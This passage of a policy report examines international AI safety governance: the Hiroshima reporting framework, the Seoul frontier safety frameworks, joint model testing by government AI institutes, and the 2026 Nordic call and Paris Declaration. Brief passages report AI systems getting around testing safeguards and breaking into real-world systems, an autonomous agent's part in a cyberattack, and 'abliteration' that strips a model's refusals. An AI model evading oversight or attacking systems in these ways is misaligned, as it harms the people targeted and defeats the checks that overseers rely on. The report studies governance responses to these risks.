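Each theme can receive only one of three marks, so small judgments can change the order. Guey and colleagues gave Bletchley 0 for emphasis on closing the global divide, although the signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. The mark is defensible because that was one passage in a long declaration, but an extra half point for development would put Bletchley level with Seoul in the index.

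In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute used five language models to rate the similarity of pairs of policy documents from 0 to 5. Experts do not always agree with such ratings. The researchers used fifteen categories drawn from the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Declaration. That they could build one list from both suggests that the two are reasonably compatible.

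The models often disagreed with each other, especially on methods for labelling AI-generated content. When three human experts rated two of the pairs, the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. On this scale, two points separate "partial overlap" from "nearly identical". The experts agreed fairly well among themselves, but Semitsu and colleagues had shown them the models' summaries, which may have made their answers more similar. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test whether different people would give the same scores.

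The choice of cases also affects the pattern. The cases were prominent examples from four blocs that had already been identified, so it is not surprising that the blocs show up in the results. More than a hundred institutions deal with AI, and a different selection might have included some that fall between the groups.

Finally, they compared documents of different ages and kinds. They scored GPAI on its 2020 founding statement, not on the later declarations, which say more about poorer countries. They scored the World AI Cooperation Organization on China's proposal, which came a month before any country signed the founding agreement. A founder can describe a new body in broad and generous terms, whereas a negotiated text also reflects what other governments refused to accept. The +2.0 score is therefore a fair summary of what China said it wanted, but weak evidence of what the organisation's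 members will do.

### How far the like-minded texts converge

The scores and the side-by-side reading both show that the like-minded texts have similar aims. Governments want AI to respect human rights, developers to test their most capable models, and poorer countries to benefit. But broader groups also accepted each of these ideas. Of the five matters compared here, only the references to democracy regularly set the narrower groups apart.

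Countries with shared values did not always agree on stricter wording. Ministers from 27 countries, some of them monarchies without elected governments, went further on risk thresholds than the G7 had. The main exception is testing. The smaller Bletchley group, made up of ten countries and the EU, gave governments a role in testing before release, while the full group of signatories did not.

Every G7 government could accept all of the texts without contradicting itself. A developer trying to follow them would find a fairly clear common principle on testing and on describing a model's limits, but no common rule on which incidents to report to whom, or on how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop.

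## Have governments and companies done what they agreed?

Many developers now test their models and describe the models' limits, in line with the texts, but this does not prove that the texts changed what developers do. A company might test a model to keep a promise, obey a law or reassure customers, and it could publish the same document in each case. The record is most complete for the reports companies file on the Hiroshima code, the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and the joint tests run by governments' AI institutes.

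### How a company reports on the Hiroshima code

G7 ministers agreed in March 2024 to monitor how companies apply the code, and the OECD designed a questionnaire to do this. It tested the questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. All thirteen kept the pledge, though Amazon did not report until the end of October, more than six months after the first deadline.

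The original questionnaire had 39 questions under seven headings (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). Companies described how they identify risks, protect their systems, publish information about them, assign responsibility for incidents, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and serve wider human interests. The OECD wanted companies to explain their methods rather than answer yes or no, and it set no page limit.

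A company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company that red-teams one in five of its models could therefore claim to red-team them all and still pass. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but an employee, journalist or regulator would probably have to discover the problem first.

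Only organisations based in OECD countries, GPAI countries or other adherents to the OECD's AI principles can take part, so companies based in China cannot report. Bogen and colleagues found that the rule also excluded organisations from 13 countries in the Hiroshima Friends Group. One of those countries was the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, a company that had accepted the more demanding Seoul Commitments.

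### Who has reported

By late November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations.

| Country | Organisations that first reported in 2025 | Organisations that first reported in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg, Romania | 4 | 1 | 5 |

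Participation seems to depend heavily on which government is promoting the process. Japan started it and supplied more of the first reports than any other country. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire. No British or Italian organisation has reported so far, although Italy held the presidency while the OECD was designing the original questionnaire.

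The 44 organisations include a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Their reports may be useful to other schools and transport companies, but can offer little guidance on testing a frontier model. Among the leading developers, Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Meta and Mistral among 17 organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire. Fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues examined the first round.

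Mistral has since pledged to report, as did more than 50 other organisations when the new version came out in May 2026. Six months later, about 20 of those the OECD named had submitted reports. More may follow, because the OECD will use reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next study.

Some organisations have also failed to keep their reports up to date. The rules for the pilot of the new version required organisations to report at least once every 12 months or risk removal from the list of participants. Of the 25 that reported in 2025, nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing again.

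### What the reports reveal

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the questionnaire. They concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Many wrote about red-teaming, or attacking their own models to test them, but rarely gave error rates or other results, such as how often the attacks succeeded.

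The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60. Length is not a reliable measure of openness, because some developers mainly linked to documents they had already published. If a company later edits a linked page, readers lose the record of what it reported.

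The questions were partly to blame. Many in effect asked whether a company had a certain practice, and a company could answer truthfully by mentioning its privacy policy. The analysis is fairly critical of large developers, although one of its ten researchers had moved to Amazon by the time it came out.

The OECD's assessment was more favourable. Perset and Fialho Esposito of the OECD examined the first 20 reports in 2025. A summary, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists some fairly specific practices. For example, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks or similar technical labels. The Hiroshima code calls for such labels "where technically feasible", so companies could fall short of that aim without breaching the code.

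Ema and colleagues interviewed the staff who wrote the reports at 11 of the first 19 companies (seven Japanese and four American) and asked what the exercise had changed. Some companies had mostly rearranged information that was already public. Others had to collect new information and get several departments to agree on it, which many found useful. This is some of the best evidence that the questionnaire changed how companies work internally. But the interviewees had a reason to justify their work, and the eight companies the researchers did not interview may have changed less.

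Participants objected strongly when the researchers showed them a sample ranking of the reports. They feared that a ranking would penalise candour and discourage companies from taking part. This is a fair worry in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that keeps quiet. But without a ranking, customers and regulators have little way to tell a careful developer from one that just writes a good report.

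### The 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris on 28 May 2026. It wanted to attract smaller firms, as well as companies that use or adapt other developers' models (OECD, 2026). The new form has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. It also has questions about AI agents, and several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

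The boxes make it possible to count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examined 31 reports from June to September 2026 and found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system around the model, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. This gap is serious because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do much more damage than the same model in a chat window. It would have been hard to find in the first round of reports. The figures still rely on the organisations' own accounts.

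G7 leaders met in Évian three weeks after the update's launch and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner and colleagues. Reports kept coming in because the OECD runs the framework and does not need a new mandate from each summit. But some companies told Ema and colleagues that they reported partly to win recognition from governments, and such companies may now see less reason to continue.

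### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had a firmer deadline. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Four companies later joined the original 16.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at about the time of the deadline. Ten came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

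The remaining six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. So 12 of the 20 signatories clearly did what they promised. The same six were still missing from a later copy of the list, which METR updated after xAI replaced its draft.

The six companies that missed the deadline include all three Chinese signatories, but also an American company and Mistral, from France, which hosted the Paris summit, so nationality explains only part of the pattern. Size probably matters too. None of the largest American developers missed the deadline, and they have more staff to write such documents and face more public attention.

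Some of the twelve would have had frameworks without the Seoul summit. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the summit opened, so the Seoul promise prompted at most nine new frameworks. It very likely prompted several of them, because Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline.

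### How good the frameworks are

Independent assessors scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and tests for them, and reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

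The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Airlines and nuclear operators have also had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The typical company therefore fell well short of what others in its industry had already put in writing.

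The vagueness of the frameworks is a more basic problem than the low scores. The assessors struggled to predict what companies would decide, or to tell whether those companies had kept their commitments. For example, a company might promise "appropriate" safeguards once its model can help a novice make a weapon. An outsider who learned that the model could do this would still not know which safeguards to look for.

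Companies have also loosened some of their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. If every developer adopted this clause, one careless release could let them all lower their requirements, though OpenAI can argue that holding back alone achieves little once a similar danger is on the market.

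A month later Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so that the company's stricter level of protection no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It made the change shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Neither company clearly broke the Seoul Commitments, which allow changes if the company explains them. This is a weakness in the Commitments, because a company can comply with them and still change a rule just before it becomes inconvenient.

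### What laws would have brought about anyway

Some of the same conduct became a legal duty in August 2025, when the EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply. In July the European Commission had published a code of practice that helps companies show they comply. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Mistral signed the code, although it had missed the Seoul deadline.

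California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state attorney general can now enforce a promise that companies such as OpenAI made in 2024, when breaking it would have risked only their reputations.

Neither law can fully explain the frameworks published in February 2025, because SB 53 did not exist yet and the EU code was still a draft. Some companies may have been preparing for the EU's rules, which they knew were coming, but the rush to publish before a summit suggests that the summit was the reason. From 2026 onwards, the laws better explain why large developers keep their frameworks. The laws also grew partly out of the companies' promises. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento required a practice that companies had already accepted, which might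 have been harder if no company had written a framework.

EU law explains more of the Hiroshima reports. Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies in the first round stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. In June 2026 the French Center for AI Safety compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions cover the same topics as the EU's rules, and that 58% of those questions (about 46% of the total) match the rules strongly or partially (the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*). A company that complies with EU law can therefore reuse much of its evidence in a Hiroshima report.

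The Hiroshima process adds public reporting, whereas much of what companies prepare under the EU rules goes to regulators. It also seems to influence who publishes. Ten French organisations have filed Hiroshima reports, compared with two German and no Italian ones, although the AI Act applies in all three countries. EU law cannot explain that difference, but a French government campaign during France's G7 presidency could. Most of the French organisations are smaller firms and consultancies, though, and some may have reported mainly for publicity. Bogen and colleagues found promotional writing among small firms in the first round of reports.

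### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network, which governments had planned at Seoul, held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In September, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) still listed Germany and Italy as members and did not list Kenya. By the time the Network started, Kenya was a member, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

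The members have run three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States | One model on mathematics, reading and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | All members except the United States | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | All members except the United States | AI agents and data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

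In the first exercise, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, questions about short texts, and exam-style questions in several languages. They also ran the model on two testing platforms. Their technical staff met every week and recorded each choice, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

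Such choices can change the same model's score. If one institute sets a low limit on the length of an answer, the model may run out of space before it finishes a calculation and get the question wrong, when it would have got it right under another institute's higher limit. Governments need to settle details like this before they can rely on each other's results. But the benchmarks did not measure anything dangerous, so the exercise could not show whether the three countries would agree that a model was unsafe.

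The second exercise came closer to that question. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. Participants also found that an AI model used as a judge did not always agree with human reviewers, which matters because institutes often use such judges to save time.

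The third exercise dealt with agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the same three leaders. One group of participants studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another studied cybersecurity. They focused on how to test agents rather than on how the models performed, because nobody had a settled method.

These exercises are fairly good evidence of agreement in practice, because institutes from different legal systems did the same work and compared findings even though no national law required it. Some of this work would probably have happened without the Seoul summit, since Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to hold at least one joint test of a public model. But Kenya seems much less likely to have tested Kiswahili prompts with Japan and Singapore if governments had not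 set up the Network.

The exercises also fall far short of the pre-release testing that governments planned at Bletchley. Individual institutes do most of that testing under their own agreements with companies. Tanner and colleagues report that the US institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements give other Network members no right to the results.

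### New names in London and Washington

Two of the founding institutes soon changed their names and purposes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department wanted the center to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

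The Network followed in December 2025, when members meeting in San Diego removed "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the renaming as a change of mandate too.

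The new name suits the three joint tests fairly well, since they had mostly been about methods. It probably also made it easier for the United States to stay. But a group that limits itself to measurement can agree on how to find a dangerous capability without agreeing on what a government or developer should do about it, and none of the tests dealt with how to respond.

Members have kept working since. They met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference (UK AISI, 2026), and in July they published advice for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). In that document the Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, lists the same ten members that founded it: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None has left, despite the change of government in Washington.

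## Can a coalition act without the United States and China?

The United States has stayed in the testing network, but since 2025 it has mostly refused to sign its partners' texts on the safety of advanced AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the later, more specific texts on frontier models. In autumn 2026 other governments began writing such texts without either country.

### Who signed what

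The table covers the main texts from the summits and the newer coalitions. The last two rows use the signatory lists of 21 September and 10 November 2026. Both texts stayed open for signature, and more governments have signed since.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | India | United Kingdom | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
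| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 64 signatories | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | No | No | No | No |
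| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Washington and Beijing signed together only at Bletchley and New Delhi, and both texts asked little of governments.

Only Canada and the Netherlands signed all five of the other texts, so at most two countries had signed all six when these lists came out. If the Seoul leaders' declaration also counts, only Canada is left. Very few countries have therefore signed consistently, and the coalition changes from one text to the next.

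### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France moved the agenda further from the dangers that had dominated Bletchley. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities that include wider access to AI, competition between companies, the future of work, and sustainability. The summit statement named safety as one of several qualities AI should have. It set no risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by then.

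China signed the summit statement, along with more than 40 other countries on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear about how global governance would work in practice and too weak on national security.

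A tougher text on security might therefore have persuaded Britain to sign but made the United States even less likely to. This fits what happened in November 2026, when Britain signed a declaration on misuse and loss of control and the United States did not. But Britain had a new prime minister by then, Andy Burnham, so domestic politics may partly explain the change.

The United States and Britain both rejoined the signatories at New Delhi, a year after Paris. Getting them back meant accepting a text with no firm commitments. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, criticises the programme for covering nearly every AI topic. With discussion so scattered, participants found it hard to build a coalition around any one issue.

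### The call for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, chose a much narrower subject. They launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, and the full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real-world systems. They made three requests:

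- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

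The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. Germany, Spain and the other EU members on the list already have the AI Act. For a country without such a law, the request is mostly a statement of what that country would like developers elsewhere to do.

The proposed institution would go further than anything governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. If one threshold were the ability to break into a hospital network without human help, and a model in California crossed it during testing, the institution could call governments together within days, but only if the developer or American officials reported the result. The United States has not endorsed the idea. The leaders also left open who would set the thresholds and what governments would have to do once they met. Stubb was more definite than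 the shared text and urged UN members to act to create such bodies.

The call launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of the leaders were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. By the Bridgetown summit two months later, 32 states supported the call.

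Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the launch list. France's absence made the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* in the French publication Le Monde Informatique. The other leaders came from countries as different as Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. They wanted companies and governments to follow international law but mentioned neither democracy nor human rights. They mainly shared a worry about the same danger, a different kind of like-mindedness from the one G7 ministers had in mind in 2023.

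### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the launch, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the council heard briefings from the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models.

All four wanted better information about incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

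Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had the most direct experience, because an autonomous AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on the company in July. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Another company could use a trace to look for the same pattern in its own systems, which is much harder to do from a short press statement. But a trace might also reveal customers' data or teach other attackers the method, so governments would still have to decide who could see it.

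The speakers were further apart on limits. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This added to his June proposal for a coalition of democracies that would deny advanced chips to adversaries. Denying chips to a rival government while relying on it to keep a global promise would cause some friction, though the Cold War arms treaties show that it is possible to do both.

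The American delegate, Kratsios, rejected new global structures, so the meeting could not commit the Council's permanent members to a common approach. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron moved the matter outside the UN. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), though the Dutch government calls it a declaration. The signatories listed the Hiroshima process, the Seoul Commitments and the September call among the efforts they were building on.

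They jointly committed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository, which might hold test methods and results. They thought the International Network, NAAIMES, could help make results easier to compare.

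A common reporting format and repository could be quite useful. At present one company might report how often its model refuses dangerous requests and another how much its model helps a novice, and nobody can tell from those numbers which model is safer. But the signatories set no date for either, and each company would presumably decide what counts as sensitive.

The commitment on responsibility contains the strongest language. Signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by competent national authorities, and accepted those authorities' oversight. They also wanted independent outsiders to evaluate models. But the United States, where OpenAI is based, has no mandatory federal standard for frontier models. The promise therefore means most in places that have already legislated, such as the EU.

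Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This wording improves on earlier voluntary texts, because a model could cause damage inside a company months before customers see it. The promise does not cover copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers, and it does not give a government the kind of switch that Mottley wants for Barbados.

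Signatories also addressed "abliteration", which means altering a model's internals so that it no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. Developers acknowledged the danger but did not promise a particular remedy, and they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

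Under the early-warning commitment, signatories want to agree on incident categories and promptly share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", even though almost everyone at the Security Council had asked for one.

| Matter | September call | November declaration |
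|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories align their categories and explore a mechanism |
| New international institution | UN members explore creating one | None |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers build the means to do it |
| Liability for damage | Not mentioned | Governments recognise that the law should clarify it |

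The most likely reason for the softer wording on testing is that developers had to sign the November text, whereas the September leaders could ask for whatever they wanted. In exchange, Macron got companies to make promises, including the one on shutdown.

### Who signed in Paris, and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, Macron presented the text with the support of 18 heads of state and government.

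The wording also differs between copies. In Canada's copy, the signatories call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. In the French and Dutch copies, they also call for urgent results on verification, which looks like a late addition. This matters because verification means checking that developers have done what they promised, but the signatories did not describe a procedure for it beyond independent evaluation.

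The Dutch list names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list had a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. It is unclear why Sakana no longer appears, particularly since the Japanese government joined at about the same time.

Four of the nine governments belong to the G7, but Germany, Italy and the United States are not on the list. Germany and the European Commission had signed in September, while Britain, France and Japan had not. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on both lists. Together the two lists cover 24 countries, including every G7 member except Italy and the United States.

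*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Google, Meta and China are missing too. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but did not sign. That is still more engagement than Kratsios's speech six weeks earlier suggested, and it gave the Treasury a chance to hear what American companies were promising abroad.

The French Center for AI Safety complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because the signatories did not agree on a limit for risk or a penalty for breaking a promise. A company could publish alarming results in the agreed format and still release the model without clearly violating anything, unless a national authority objected.

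### Computing power

The strongest evidence against a coalition's power is the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of top AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. Even if every other country joined, the coalition would have about two-thirds of China's capacity and less than a seventh of America's.

Europe's plans will not soon change this. In Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres together worth around €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about $33 billion, or one-sixteenth of what the largest cloud companies will spend in 2026, according to industry estimates. Von der Leyen thought Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

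Those shares matter most for building frontier models. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a coalition with a tenth of the world's capacity could evaluate every important model if developers gave it access. But the coalition could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model, and without the company's cooperation it might not learn that the model existed.

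### Market access and EU law

A coalition does not need American or Chinese consent to set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, and the EU already sets such conditions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

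Macron's proposal to tie market access to the November principles would turn a voluntary text into something close to a licence condition, at least in countries willing to enforce it. The existing law makes this plausible for the EU. It is much less plausible for Sierra Leone or Bahrain, because few companies would change a frontier model to keep customers there.

Control over market access also gives a coalition limited influence. If a developer delays or cancels a European release, European businesses lose the product, while the developer still uses the model internally and sells it elsewhere. Some of the worst risks in the November declaration, such as loss of control during training, can arise even if a model has no European customers. A government that blocks an American model because it lacks a required test may also face trade retaliation from the United States.

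### Chips

The Netherlands and Japan have a rarer source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals chipmakers need. Both governments signed in November. In theory they could bar these companies from supplying any chipmaker whose chips go to a developer that ignores safety rules.

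In practice, the threat is hardly usable against the United States. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say over where they go, and both countries depend on American military protection. A halt would also work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. The supply chain also passes through Taiwan and South Korea, and neither was on the November list.

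The same governments have also promised to help the United States protect the supply chain. Britain and Japan signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration six days after the Paris meeting (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration doesn't stop them from requiring safety tests, but a country that has just joined a partnership to keep chips moving between friendly countries is unlikely to cut off its most powerful member over a missing test.

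### Company signatures

The coalition obtained promises about frontier models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft by dealing with them directly, despite the American government's refusal. This may be its best result so far. If the companies publish their evaluations in a common format, a regulator in Oslo or Freetown can read them without asking the American government.

Competitive pressure could still weaken these promises. A company that pauses a training run to honour the shutdown commitment could fall months behind a rival that made no such promise. Google and Meta did not make the promises, and OpenAI's framework already lets it adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival.

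They are also exposed to pressure from home. According to GPD, the US government cut ties with Anthropic's products in early 2026 and designated the company a national security risk, after it refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The American authorities can therefore make a voluntary restriction very expensive, and in June they showed they could also interrupt a company's exports overnight. No government on the November list could have protected Anthropic from either action.

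### A coalition of middle powers

Some governments and campaigners see these weaknesses as a reason for "middle powers" to combine. These are states with some economic and diplomatic weight but no prospect of matching the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew attention to the idea in a speech at Davos in January 2026 and later signed both the September and November texts.

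Suppose an independent safety evaluation would cost a developer $200 million a year, and a country brings it $50 million a year in profit. If that country alone demands the evaluation, the developer does better by leaving. If ten such countries demand it, the developer would lose $500 million a year by leaving, so it does better by complying. The countries must all accept the same evaluation, though, because ten different ones could cost more than the developer earns in those markets.

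The countries also have to maintain a common position. Once the developer threatens to leave, each government has an incentive to make a private deal to keep the product. EU members share a law and a regulator to prevent this. Canada, Japan, Norway and Kenya share neither, and so far their joint texts provide no penalty for a member that gives in.

GPD wants such a coalition to focus on a few subjects where it could make progress within two years. After New Delhi, GPD listed red lines for certain AI capabilities and uses, guidelines on transparency about capabilities and safeguards, and standard ways to report incidents. Governments took up parts of the transparency and incident proposals in September and November. They have not agreed on a red line, which would require them to say what they would do to a company that crossed it.

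GPD is less definite about where the coalition should meet. It mentions technical standards bodies, the OECD and GPAI, the G7, the UN's Global Dialogue and the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host. The United States belongs to several of these and could slow work there, so the middle powers may have to settle details among themselves first.

Britain and Norway are already doing some of this on a small scale. Three days after the Paris meeting, their ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries' AI institutes will share best practice on security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge about advanced systems. Norway is not a member of the International Network in its own right, so this gives its evaluators direct contact with one of the most experienced testing bodies. The ministers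 said the statement created no legal obligations, and they committed only to "explore" most of the work.

### Britain's G20 presidency

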